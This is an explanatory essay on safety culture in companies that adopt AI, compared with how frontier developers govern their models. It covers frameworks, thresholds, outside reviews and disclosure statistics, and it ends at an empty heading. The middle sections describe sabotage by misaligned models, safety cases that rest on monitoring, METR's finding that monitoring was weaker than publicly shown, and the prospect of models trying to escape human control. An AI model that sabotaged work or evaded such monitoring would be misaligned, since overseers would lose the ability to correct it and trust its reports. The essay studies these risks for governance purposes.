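# Safety culture in companies where AI is not the main business

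## What safety culture means and when AI is a side project

Most companies that use artificial intelligence make their money from something else. A bank may use a model to decide who gets a loan, and a carmaker may write software that steers its cars. These are adopting companies, which build or buy AI to support another line of work. AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop AI as their main business and attract most of the public debate about AI safety. But someone whose loan application fails, or whose insurance claim stalls, has usually been affected by an adopting company's AI. How carefully that company handles its AI depends partly on its written rules and partly on the habits of the people who work under them. Accident investigators call those habits safety culture, a term that predates the AI these companies use.

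### From Chernobyl to Tempe

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant, so the group wrote the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes nuclear safety the overriding priority and gives every safety issue as much attention as it deserves.

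The group divided safety culture into two parts. Management provides a framework of policies, lines of authority, money and an internal safety oversight unit, and staff at every level respond to that framework, well or badly. The group warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them "mechanically". It also expected everyone in the industry to respond to its description with "But this is what we do already". It proposed looking for tangible signs of attitudes that nobody can observe directly, and attached a long list of questions to help find them. Outsiders studying a bank or an insurer likewise cannot see what its staff believe about AI, but they can sometimes see whom it hired, who has the authority to stop a launch and who noticed the last fault.

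The experts later changed their account of Chernobyl. According to the IAEA, new evidence led them to emphasize the operators' actions less and the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems more. It also exposed poor regulation and safety management across the Soviet nuclear industry. A company that blames an AI failure on the employee nearest to it may similarly be overlooking problems in the system's design or in how the company manages safety.

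The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, applied the term to AI in its report on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. That report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), takes safety culture to mean the shared values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation manages safety. The NTSB conceded that no single definition exists, but its wording has an advantage over the IAEA's because it treats every organisation as having a safety culture, even if a weak one. The IAEA described a *good* culture, so a plant that put output first would, strictly, have no safety culture.

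Silbey (2009) observed in *Taming Prometheus* that safety culture had become a stock explanation for accidents and a stock recipe for improvement. The explanation can easily become circular, with the accident taken as proof of the poor culture that supposedly caused it. Avoiding this requires evidence that does not depend on the harm, such as how often managers enforced a rule before anything went wrong.

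### Culture and governance

Governance is a company's written rules, roles and committees. Culture is what people do under pressure, when a deadline is close and following the rule is inconvenient. A company can have extensive governance without much of a safety culture.

In April 2026, a case at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, showed that a company can have careful AI rules that its staff don't follow. The firm gives lawyers access to generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) only after they finish two training modules, and it tracks and verifies completion. It also has a separate procedure for reviewing legal citations. An assessment based on these documents would have rated the firm highly, but its lawyers filed a court motion containing citations that an AI tool had invented. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group,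 apologised to the judge in a letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. He wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" and that the citation review had also missed the errors. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that it was an emergency motion, the kind of work where habit matters more than written policy. One filing is little evidence of how the firm's other lawyers behave, and Dietderich had every reason to blame conduct rather than the rules.

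Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations can write rules and then work around them without acting in bad faith. Organisations adopt offices, policies and programmes partly because courts, professions and public opinion expect them, and an organisation without them looks negligent. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and following them to the letter takes time. Organisations therefore decouple the two, keeping the formal structure but letting daily work depart from it. They also keep inspection light, since serious inspection would put the gap on record. The organisation keeps functioning through a "logic of confidence", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly.

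Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, and less of it where buyers can easily judge the product. Much corporate AI is closer to the school case. A lender, for example, can count the borrowers who defaulted but cannot easily count the sound ones its model turned away. An AI committee that meets every quarter and has never delayed anything would be a fair sign of decoupling, though not proof, since perhaps nothing needed delaying. Meyer and Rowan still saw some value in ceremonial structures, because people who publicly commit themselves to one often work harder behind the scenes to make things work.

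The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different failure, and arguably a worse one, because in her account people obey the rules. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas in a booster rocket. She had expected to find managers breaking safety rules, but she told Davies in a 1996 interview that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". The idea of an acceptable risk had shifted. Engineers found damage to the seals after flights, studied it and applied fixes, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Each return made the next sign of damage look ordinary. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

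Vaughan's *System Effects* identifies two conditions that kept the process going. One was a culture of production, in which schedule and budget left no room for a thorough analysis of ambiguous, low-level problems. The other was what she called structural secrecy, meaning that the layout of the organisation hid the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. NASA held a formal, adversarial four-tier review, open to all, before every launch, but the review approved the drift because the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for data. The internal safety office drew its funding and authority from the organisation it was supposed to check. It lost staff and could not run its own tests. After Challenger, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office but left the safety staff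 at each of its centres reporting to that centre's director. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating damage from falling foam in much the same way.

These two accounts call for different evidence. An auditor can find a gap between rules and practice by comparing them. But if deviance has become normal, the auditor finds nothing wrong, because the accepted threshold has moved. For example, a fraud model might drift a little further outside its tolerance each quarter, with a signed exception each time and no visible harm.

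### A test for side projects

It is not always obvious whether AI counts as a side project. It helps to ask what share of revenue the AI brings in, how far down the reporting line the person in charge of it sits, and whether the company could survive without it.

A carmaker's robotaxi subsidiary is a clear case of AI as a side project. It earns very little compared with car sales, its head works outside the main car business, and the parent company can close it. General Motors, for example, stopped funding robotaxi work at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024 and went on selling cars.

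A bank's credit model is harder to classify. It has no revenue of its own, since the bank earns interest on loans and doesn't sell the scores, and its manager typically sits some way below the chief executive. But a large consumer lender that switched off its models tomorrow would have to go back to loan officers and simple scorecards, and it might not be able to process its applications at all. The bank is plainly an adopting company, and its AI is a side project in the sense that nobody there thinks of AI as the business, even though the business depends on it every day.

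Whether AI is a side project at Tesla depends on the measure. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was flat at $28.05 billion and operating income fell 56% as spending on AI and the Optimus robot climbed. Cars brought in $20.56 billion, about 73% of revenue, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* by the Tencent journalist 苏 (2026). *Tesla bricht der Gewinn drastisch weg* (ntv, 2026) says that Elon Musk wants to turn the company towards robots and robotaxis, but that for now it must still earn its money by selling electric cars. However, research and development spending rose 69% in a year, by 苏's figures, and more than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription to the company's supervised self-driving software. Tesla credits those subscriptions with part of the improvement in its margin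 on cars, so the 73% includes some income from AI. The AI work also has the chief executive's personal attention, which is unusual for a side project.

Meta is hard to classify for another reason. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertising, so AI is a sideline by the first question. But AI selects the posts and advertisements users see, and without it the advertising business would not exist in anything like its present form. Meta also develops its own large general-purpose models, as an AI company does.

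Whether AI is a side project at Waymo depends on whether one looks at Waymo alone or at its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, and robotaxis are a small venture that it could close. Waymo's only business is self-driving cars. Alphabet matters more for questions about money, but for questions about culture it is probably more useful to look at the organisation whose managers decide when a system is ready for the road. By that measure, Waymo looks like an AI company.

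The test works well when AI is a separate product the company might sell, but poorly when AI is a component of another product or the company is partway through changing its business. Tesla and Meta are better treated as mixed cases.

### Four ways in

AI enters an adopting company by four routes, and each leads past different gatekeepers.

A company may build an AI system in-house, as when a bank's analysts develop a credit model. The company is then both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its ordinary managers are in charge, and any internal review that already covers their work can cover the model too.

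A company may instead build the AI in a separate unit, with its own premises, engineers and pace. This attracts specialists and frees them from the parent company's paperwork, but it can also leave them without the parent's safety staff. Uber's self-driving arm was one of six divisions and employed over 1,000 people, yet the NTSB found that it had no safety division at the time of the crash.

A company that buys a finished AI product only deploys it. The contract gives lawyers and purchasing staff a chance to ask questions before they sign, but they usually cannot inspect the training data or the code, and they have less bargaining power after they sign.

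The last and least noticeable route is through software the company already owns. A supplier adds an AI feature, such as an assistant in the office suite or a ranking tool in the recruitment system, and an administrator switches it on or never switches it off. The company buys nothing new, so nothing prompts a review. If a company keeps an AI register (a list of its AI systems with an owner and a risk rating for each), these features are the most likely to be missing from it.

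### Neglect or inheritance

Some people worry about AI in adopting companies and others are fairly relaxed about it, often for the same reason, which is that AI is not the companies' main business.

The neglect hypothesis is the claim that AI gets too little attention, expertise and authority when it is a side project. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Senior managers give their attention, and their best people, to whatever earns the money.
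2. A side project earns little, and few senior managers understand it.
3. The people who oversee it are therefore few, inexpert or too junior to stop a launch.
4. Weak oversight lets more faults through and notices fewer of them.

It is doubtful that giving AI more attention makes it safer. The shuttle was central to NASA's work, and pressure to fly contributed to its failures. A company that depends on its AI has strong reasons to examine it closely but equally strong reasons not to delay it, while a carmaker can close its robotaxi division and stay in business. A shortage of money does not necessarily make an organisation unsafe either. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) compared NASA with American air traffic control, which had also lacked funds for decades, and asked why NASA suffered repeated catastrophes while air traffic control stayed safe. One difference she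 identified was that the shuttle was experimental, while aeroplanes were standardised. By analogy, thin oversight might do less damage with a familiar credit-scoring method than with an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.

The inheritance hypothesis is the claim that side-project AI is safer because it falls under the company's existing risk controls and regulators. Its premises are these:

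1. Companies in regulated or dangerous trades already have controls, such as the three lines of defence (the business that takes a risk, an independent risk function and internal audit).
2. Those controls reach the company's AI.
3. They suit AI, so that the people who operate them can recognise its faults.
4. Staff follow them in practice.

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, offers some support for the view that the inheritance is valuable. It argues that AI developers' risk practices have developed "in a vacuum". Financial institutions assign each type of risk to one person and have those people meet as a committee, which was not standard practice in AI risk management when the commentary was published.

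But every premise can fail. A clothing retailer has far fewer controls to inherit than a bank. Controls may not cover a separate unit, or a feature that arrived in a software update. They may also be a poor fit for AI. The same commentary lists ways in which AI risk is unusual: it changes within months, often involves an adversary, is broad, and can harm society at large. The last seems the most serious, because most risk management developed to protect the organisation that pays for it. A bank's controls, for example, guard against bad loans. Wrongly refusing an applicant because of a model's error costs the bank very little, and the old controls may never detect the mistake unless a regulator takes an interest. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review was also an inherited control, and it did not catch the invented citations.

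The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find.

| | If neglect is the better explanation | If inheritance is the better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Few specialists; AI duties added to other jobs; overseers report to the managers who want the launch | Established risk staff cover AI, report separately and can block a launch |
| Testing | Builders test their own work, or the company accepts the supplier's word; little checking after launch | Validation, meaning tests by people who did not build the model and do not profit from its use; checks continue after launch |
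| Disclosure | Little to anyone, regulators included | Detailed records for regulators, though perhaps little for the public |
| Incidents | Customers, journalists or opponents find the faults; similar faults recur | The company's own checks find most faults early; repairs last |

A company that publishes nothing about its AI may be hiding neglect, or it may be reporting in full to a supervisor who keeps the file confidential. Raw counts of incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or could readily have done so, are even weaker evidence of safety culture. A company may record few incidents because its controls work or because nobody is looking. Who found a fault and how long it had been present are more informative. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing law firm, flagged the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell.

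## How AI companies govern the models they build

OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to inherit risk controls from, so they wrote their own. The main document is a frontier safety framework, in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") models names the dangerous abilities it will look for and the steps it will take if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies that make them, lists twelve developers that had published a framework by about the end of 2025. The list includes Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver, but no banks, insurers or carmakers.

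These frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as an epidemic that someone engineers with a model's help. They have little bearing on the harms adopting companies usually cause, and do not cover, for example, a lender's model that wrongly refuses an applicant. They are still a reasonable yardstick for how thoroughly a company tests and restrains its AI.

### From a named danger to a release decision

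The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July names four dangers. Two involve chemical and biological weapons: a model might help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, or it might stand in for the rare experts who could design new ones. The third is sabotage by a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend. The fourth is the automation of research, especially AI research, because it could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

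A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's specialists test for this ability with tasks called capability evaluations. In 2024 the company stopped fixing the tests in advance because it thought fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its staff now have to argue from whatever evidence they have.

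A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous requests, although trusted users can get exemptions. Testers and bounty hunters try to get round the classifiers. Security controls guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the Trust have to approve the assessment only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little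 to the risk that rivals already pose.

The threshold for automated research is harder to define. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed badly without AI's help. It reasoned that a steady trend may continue, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

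OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity abilities, and AI's capacity to improve itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra safeguards could enable severe harm. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Google can release a model broadly only after an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.

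In all three companies, insiders whose careers depend on the company's success normally make the final decision. But at Anthropic, the Trust must also approve the assessment when the company's case relies heavily on the risk that rivals already pose. This falls short of validation because the Trust approves a written report and does not test the model.

### Rewriting the thresholds

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, and all three did so in 2025 and 2026.

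OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Under the revision, the company stopped tracking persuasion and manipulation as a catastrophic risk and handled them through its terms of service instead. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, or a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

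Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and explained more fully how it assesses risk. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomes the new levels and a higher security standard. It also finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on Google's own judgement.

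Anthropic's change went furthest. Its earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with two lists: measures it expects to take regardless of what others do, and more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a highly capable model under either of two conditions, both hard to establish from inside one company: Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, or it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and that its own are not yet as good.

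Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, broadly accepts the change in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

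In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August risk report, Anthropic conceded that its models may give relevant threat actors significant help, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold.

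Anthropic's change to the wording of its threshold looks uncomfortably like the drift Vaughan described at NASA, where engineers kept within the rules while the idea of acceptable risk changed. Anthropic says the new wording matches the real threat better, and it may be right, since the old phrase "significantly help" is vague. It also publishes a log of every change, so outsiders can see the threshold move, though they can't stop it.

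### Risk reports and outside review

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models together, including some that only its own staff use, and has to explain why their benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the company's safety policy.

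Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the rud.is blog, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in a safeguard. A second commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with alarming disclosures that it did not have to make. Few companies that adopt AI publish anything comparable about the AI they use.

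Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, but it had not done so when The Next Web covered the August report. Outside review has therefore depended largely on Anthropic's willingness to invite it. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk from misaligned models very low but "not fully negligible". In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

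METR's October 2026 review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change its conclusions.

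Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show how the argument runs:

1. The models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly.
2. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has escaped notice is very unlikely, partly because Anthropic's own assessments would probably have found it.
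3. The harm to expect from milder or more occasional misalignment is low, and safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from it.
4. If a model did have pervasive, unnoticed misalignment, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly for the first reason. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

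A model's limited ability protects people only until a more capable model replaces it, and these companies replace their models within months. In its own policy, Anthropic expects early safety arguments to "rely heavily on capability limitations" and later ones to need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave. METR found those last three parts less convincing.

METR's access then improved greatly. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published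 in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

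Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees (which METR discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority. METR has nevertheless published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem that more independence would not solve. Auditors have little to verify in the ordinary sense, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

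### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of these companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathers the evidence, including companies' answers to a survey, and a panel of independent experts awards grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero).

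Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall.

| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
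| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

The companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which concerns their readiness to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Information sharing also has the most indicators, so a company could improve its grades by publishing more without making its models any safer. Changes in what companies published could also explain why some rose two places or fell three between editions, since their habits probably didn't change that much.

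eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. It also gives the underlying numbers, which show how coarse the letters are. Anthropic's 2.66 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 was just short of a C+, while Google DeepMind got the same C as OpenAI with 2.01. Some readers may also discount the institute's severity, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. And because the Index grades AI developers, it offers no comparison with a bank or a carmaker.

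### What the law requires

Until California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, a developer could abandon its framework without breaking any law written for frontier AI. The act's strictest requirements apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large bank meets the revenue test, but these requirements apply to it only if it also trains a model of that size.

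A company covered by the law must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law does not set a maximum level of risk, so each company chooses its own thresholds.

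Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and protect the models from theft. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the market. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

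The law has already visibly changed what companies write down. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It includes a risk tier for harmful manipulation, which the company had dropped from its voluntary framework a year earlier. The EU code requires signatories to assess that risk.

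A company can also weaken its obligations by writing a separate framework for legal compliance. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, which need not be its most demanding one. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that Anthropic created a compliance framework that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

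### Whether a safety mission produces a safety culture

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe safety as part of their purpose, so one might expect them to have stronger safety cultures than companies that sell cars or loans. The best evidence for this is the money they gave up. In his reply to Calvin in October 2026, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, including strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were costly, and rates the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

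Calvin's own list included Anthropic's heavy spending on automating AI research and its retreat from unilateral commitments. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of the episodes better, but he defended its strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by building AI responsibly, and that this works far better if it is at the frontier.

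The trouble with this argument is that it turns keeping up with rivals into a safety goal. At NASA, people who worried about the shuttle could at least see the launch schedule as opposed to safety. At a company that believes its influence depends on staying in front, a delay seems to reduce safety as well as revenue, so it is harder for an employee to argue for one. Anthropic's policy also fits awkwardly with the IAEA's idea of safety as the overriding priority, because the policy's strongest measures depend on what competitors do. A nuclear operator rarely faces that dilemma, because its regulator's rules also apply to its competitors.

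Competition seems to explain the changes to the frameworks better than the companies' missions do. According to Axios, the Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic and OpenAI were founded with safety as part of their stated purpose, while Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company make most of their money from advertising.

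## Staffing AI oversight: risk teams, registers and boards

Banks, insurers and carmakers publish far less than Anthropic or OpenAI about how they control their AI, so outsiders have to gather the details from annual reports, privacy policies and sustainability pages. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest attempt to do this. It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors.

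### What 2,972 companies disclose

The researchers gave more places in the sample to industries where they thought AI posed a greater risk to workers and human rights, and picked mainly the largest companies in each. They aimed for roughly 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones, and let investors nominate companies. They used a large language model to fill in a questionnaire from each company's public documents, and instructed it to record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Anything that needed interpretation went into a separate notes field, and the answer counted as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

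| What the company discloses | Share of companies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,190 |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% | 920 |
| At least one type of AI impact assessment | 28% | 836 |
| A way to trace an AI system's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% | 460 |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 370 |
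| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% | 110 |
| An AI register | 2.7% | 80 |
| An AI safety and security taskforce | 2.5% | 75 |

The shares generally fall as the item gets closer to daily work. A board can take on oversight of AI by adding a line to a committee's terms of reference, whereas compiling a register means finding out what AI is used across the company. Some board oversight is probably thin. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite a Harvard Law School finding that 13% of companies in the S&P 500 have a director with AI expertise, and a Deloitte survey in which 14% of boards regularly discussed AI. The gap between that 14% and the study's 40% is wide, but the samples differ, so it doesn't measure how many boards oversee AI in name only.

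Another gap is that many companies report assessing the possible harms of AI without reporting who would deal with them. An impact assessment describes what an AI system could do to people, and a human-oversight policy specifies who watches the system and who can step in. Of the 836 companies that disclose an assessment, 28.7% also disclose a policy, which leaves nearly 600 that do not.

Large companies are considerably more likely to report AI oversight than small ones. Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 50.8% report a body that oversees AI and 46.5% report staff or other resources for governing it. Among those worth less than $2 billion, the figures are 30% and 22%. Small companies have fewer people to spare, so their low figures are weak evidence that they neglect AI in particular. This explanation is less convincing for the largest companies, more than half of which also disclose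 no dedicated resources.

### Frameworks and registers by sector

About 13% of the companies say they follow a named framework for governing AI, such as the EU's AI Act or the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. (One page of the study gives 28.7%, but according to the next sentence nearly nine in ten companies name no framework, which fits only the lower figure.) The share is highest in communication services (34.4%), followed by information technology (26.6%) and finance (24.1%). It is 9.7% among industrial companies and 2.9% among energy companies.

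Under the inheritance hypothesis, we would expect finance to come first, since banks and insurers have long experience of supervision, but naming a framework is a poor test of inherited controls. Of the companies that name one, 53% name the AI Act, a law that the companies it covers must follow. Another 43.6% mention something outside the study's list of standard frameworks, including their own schemes.

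Registers are a better test because they are working tools. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO give figures of 31% for finance and 21% for IT, but don't make clear what these are percentages of. They might be the share of each sector's companies that have a register, or the share of all companies with registers that belong to each sector. The sizes of the sectors show which reading is correct.

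The study prints a total of 192 financial companies. However, its three financial subsectors contain 35, 170 and 12 companies, which makes 217. The eleven printed sector totals add up to 2,947, which is 25 short of the full sample, and replacing 192 with 217 makes up exactly the missing 25. So 217 is almost certainly right. There are 355 IT companies. The calculation then runs:

1. If the percentages were rates within each sector, about 67 financial companies (31% of 217) and 75 IT companies (21% of 355) would have registers. That makes 142, but only about 80 companies in the whole sample have one, so this reading fails.
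2. If they are shares of the 80 register-holders, about 25 are financial companies and 17 are IT companies.
3. The rate in finance is therefore about 25 in 217, or 11.5%, and in IT about 17 in 355, or 4.8%.
4. The other 38 registers belong to the remaining 2,400 companies, a rate of 1.6%.

A financial company is thus more than twice as likely as an IT company to disclose a register, and about seven times as likely as a company in any other sector. Only 25 financial companies disclose one, so a handful more or fewer would shift the rate by a couple of points but wouldn't change the order. Expertise can't explain the lead, since IT companies presumably know more about AI than banks do. A more likely reason is that supervisors expected banks to keep inventories of their models well before generative AI appeared, and a bank with such a list can add AI to it. This is the study's best support for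 the inheritance hypothesis. Even so, almost nine in ten financial companies disclose no register.

A good register tracks risks as well as listing systems. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) built for itself after finding that no commercial product suited it. The software catalogues every internal and client project, and consultants get a first assessment of the risks before a project begins. If the project goes ahead, specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law assess it in full and record the safeguards it needs. The executive responsible can see how the risks change during the project. Projects that BCG classes as high-risk, including some that involve children, also go to a council of senior executives.

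A register of AI systems works well for new projects, because starting one creates an entry. Software updates can add AI features without creating an entry, so someone has to keep checking the company's existing software as suppliers change their products. Naming each system's owner matters as much as listing the system, because staff need to know whom to ring if a fault emerges on a Friday evening.

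### Why disclosure is weak evidence

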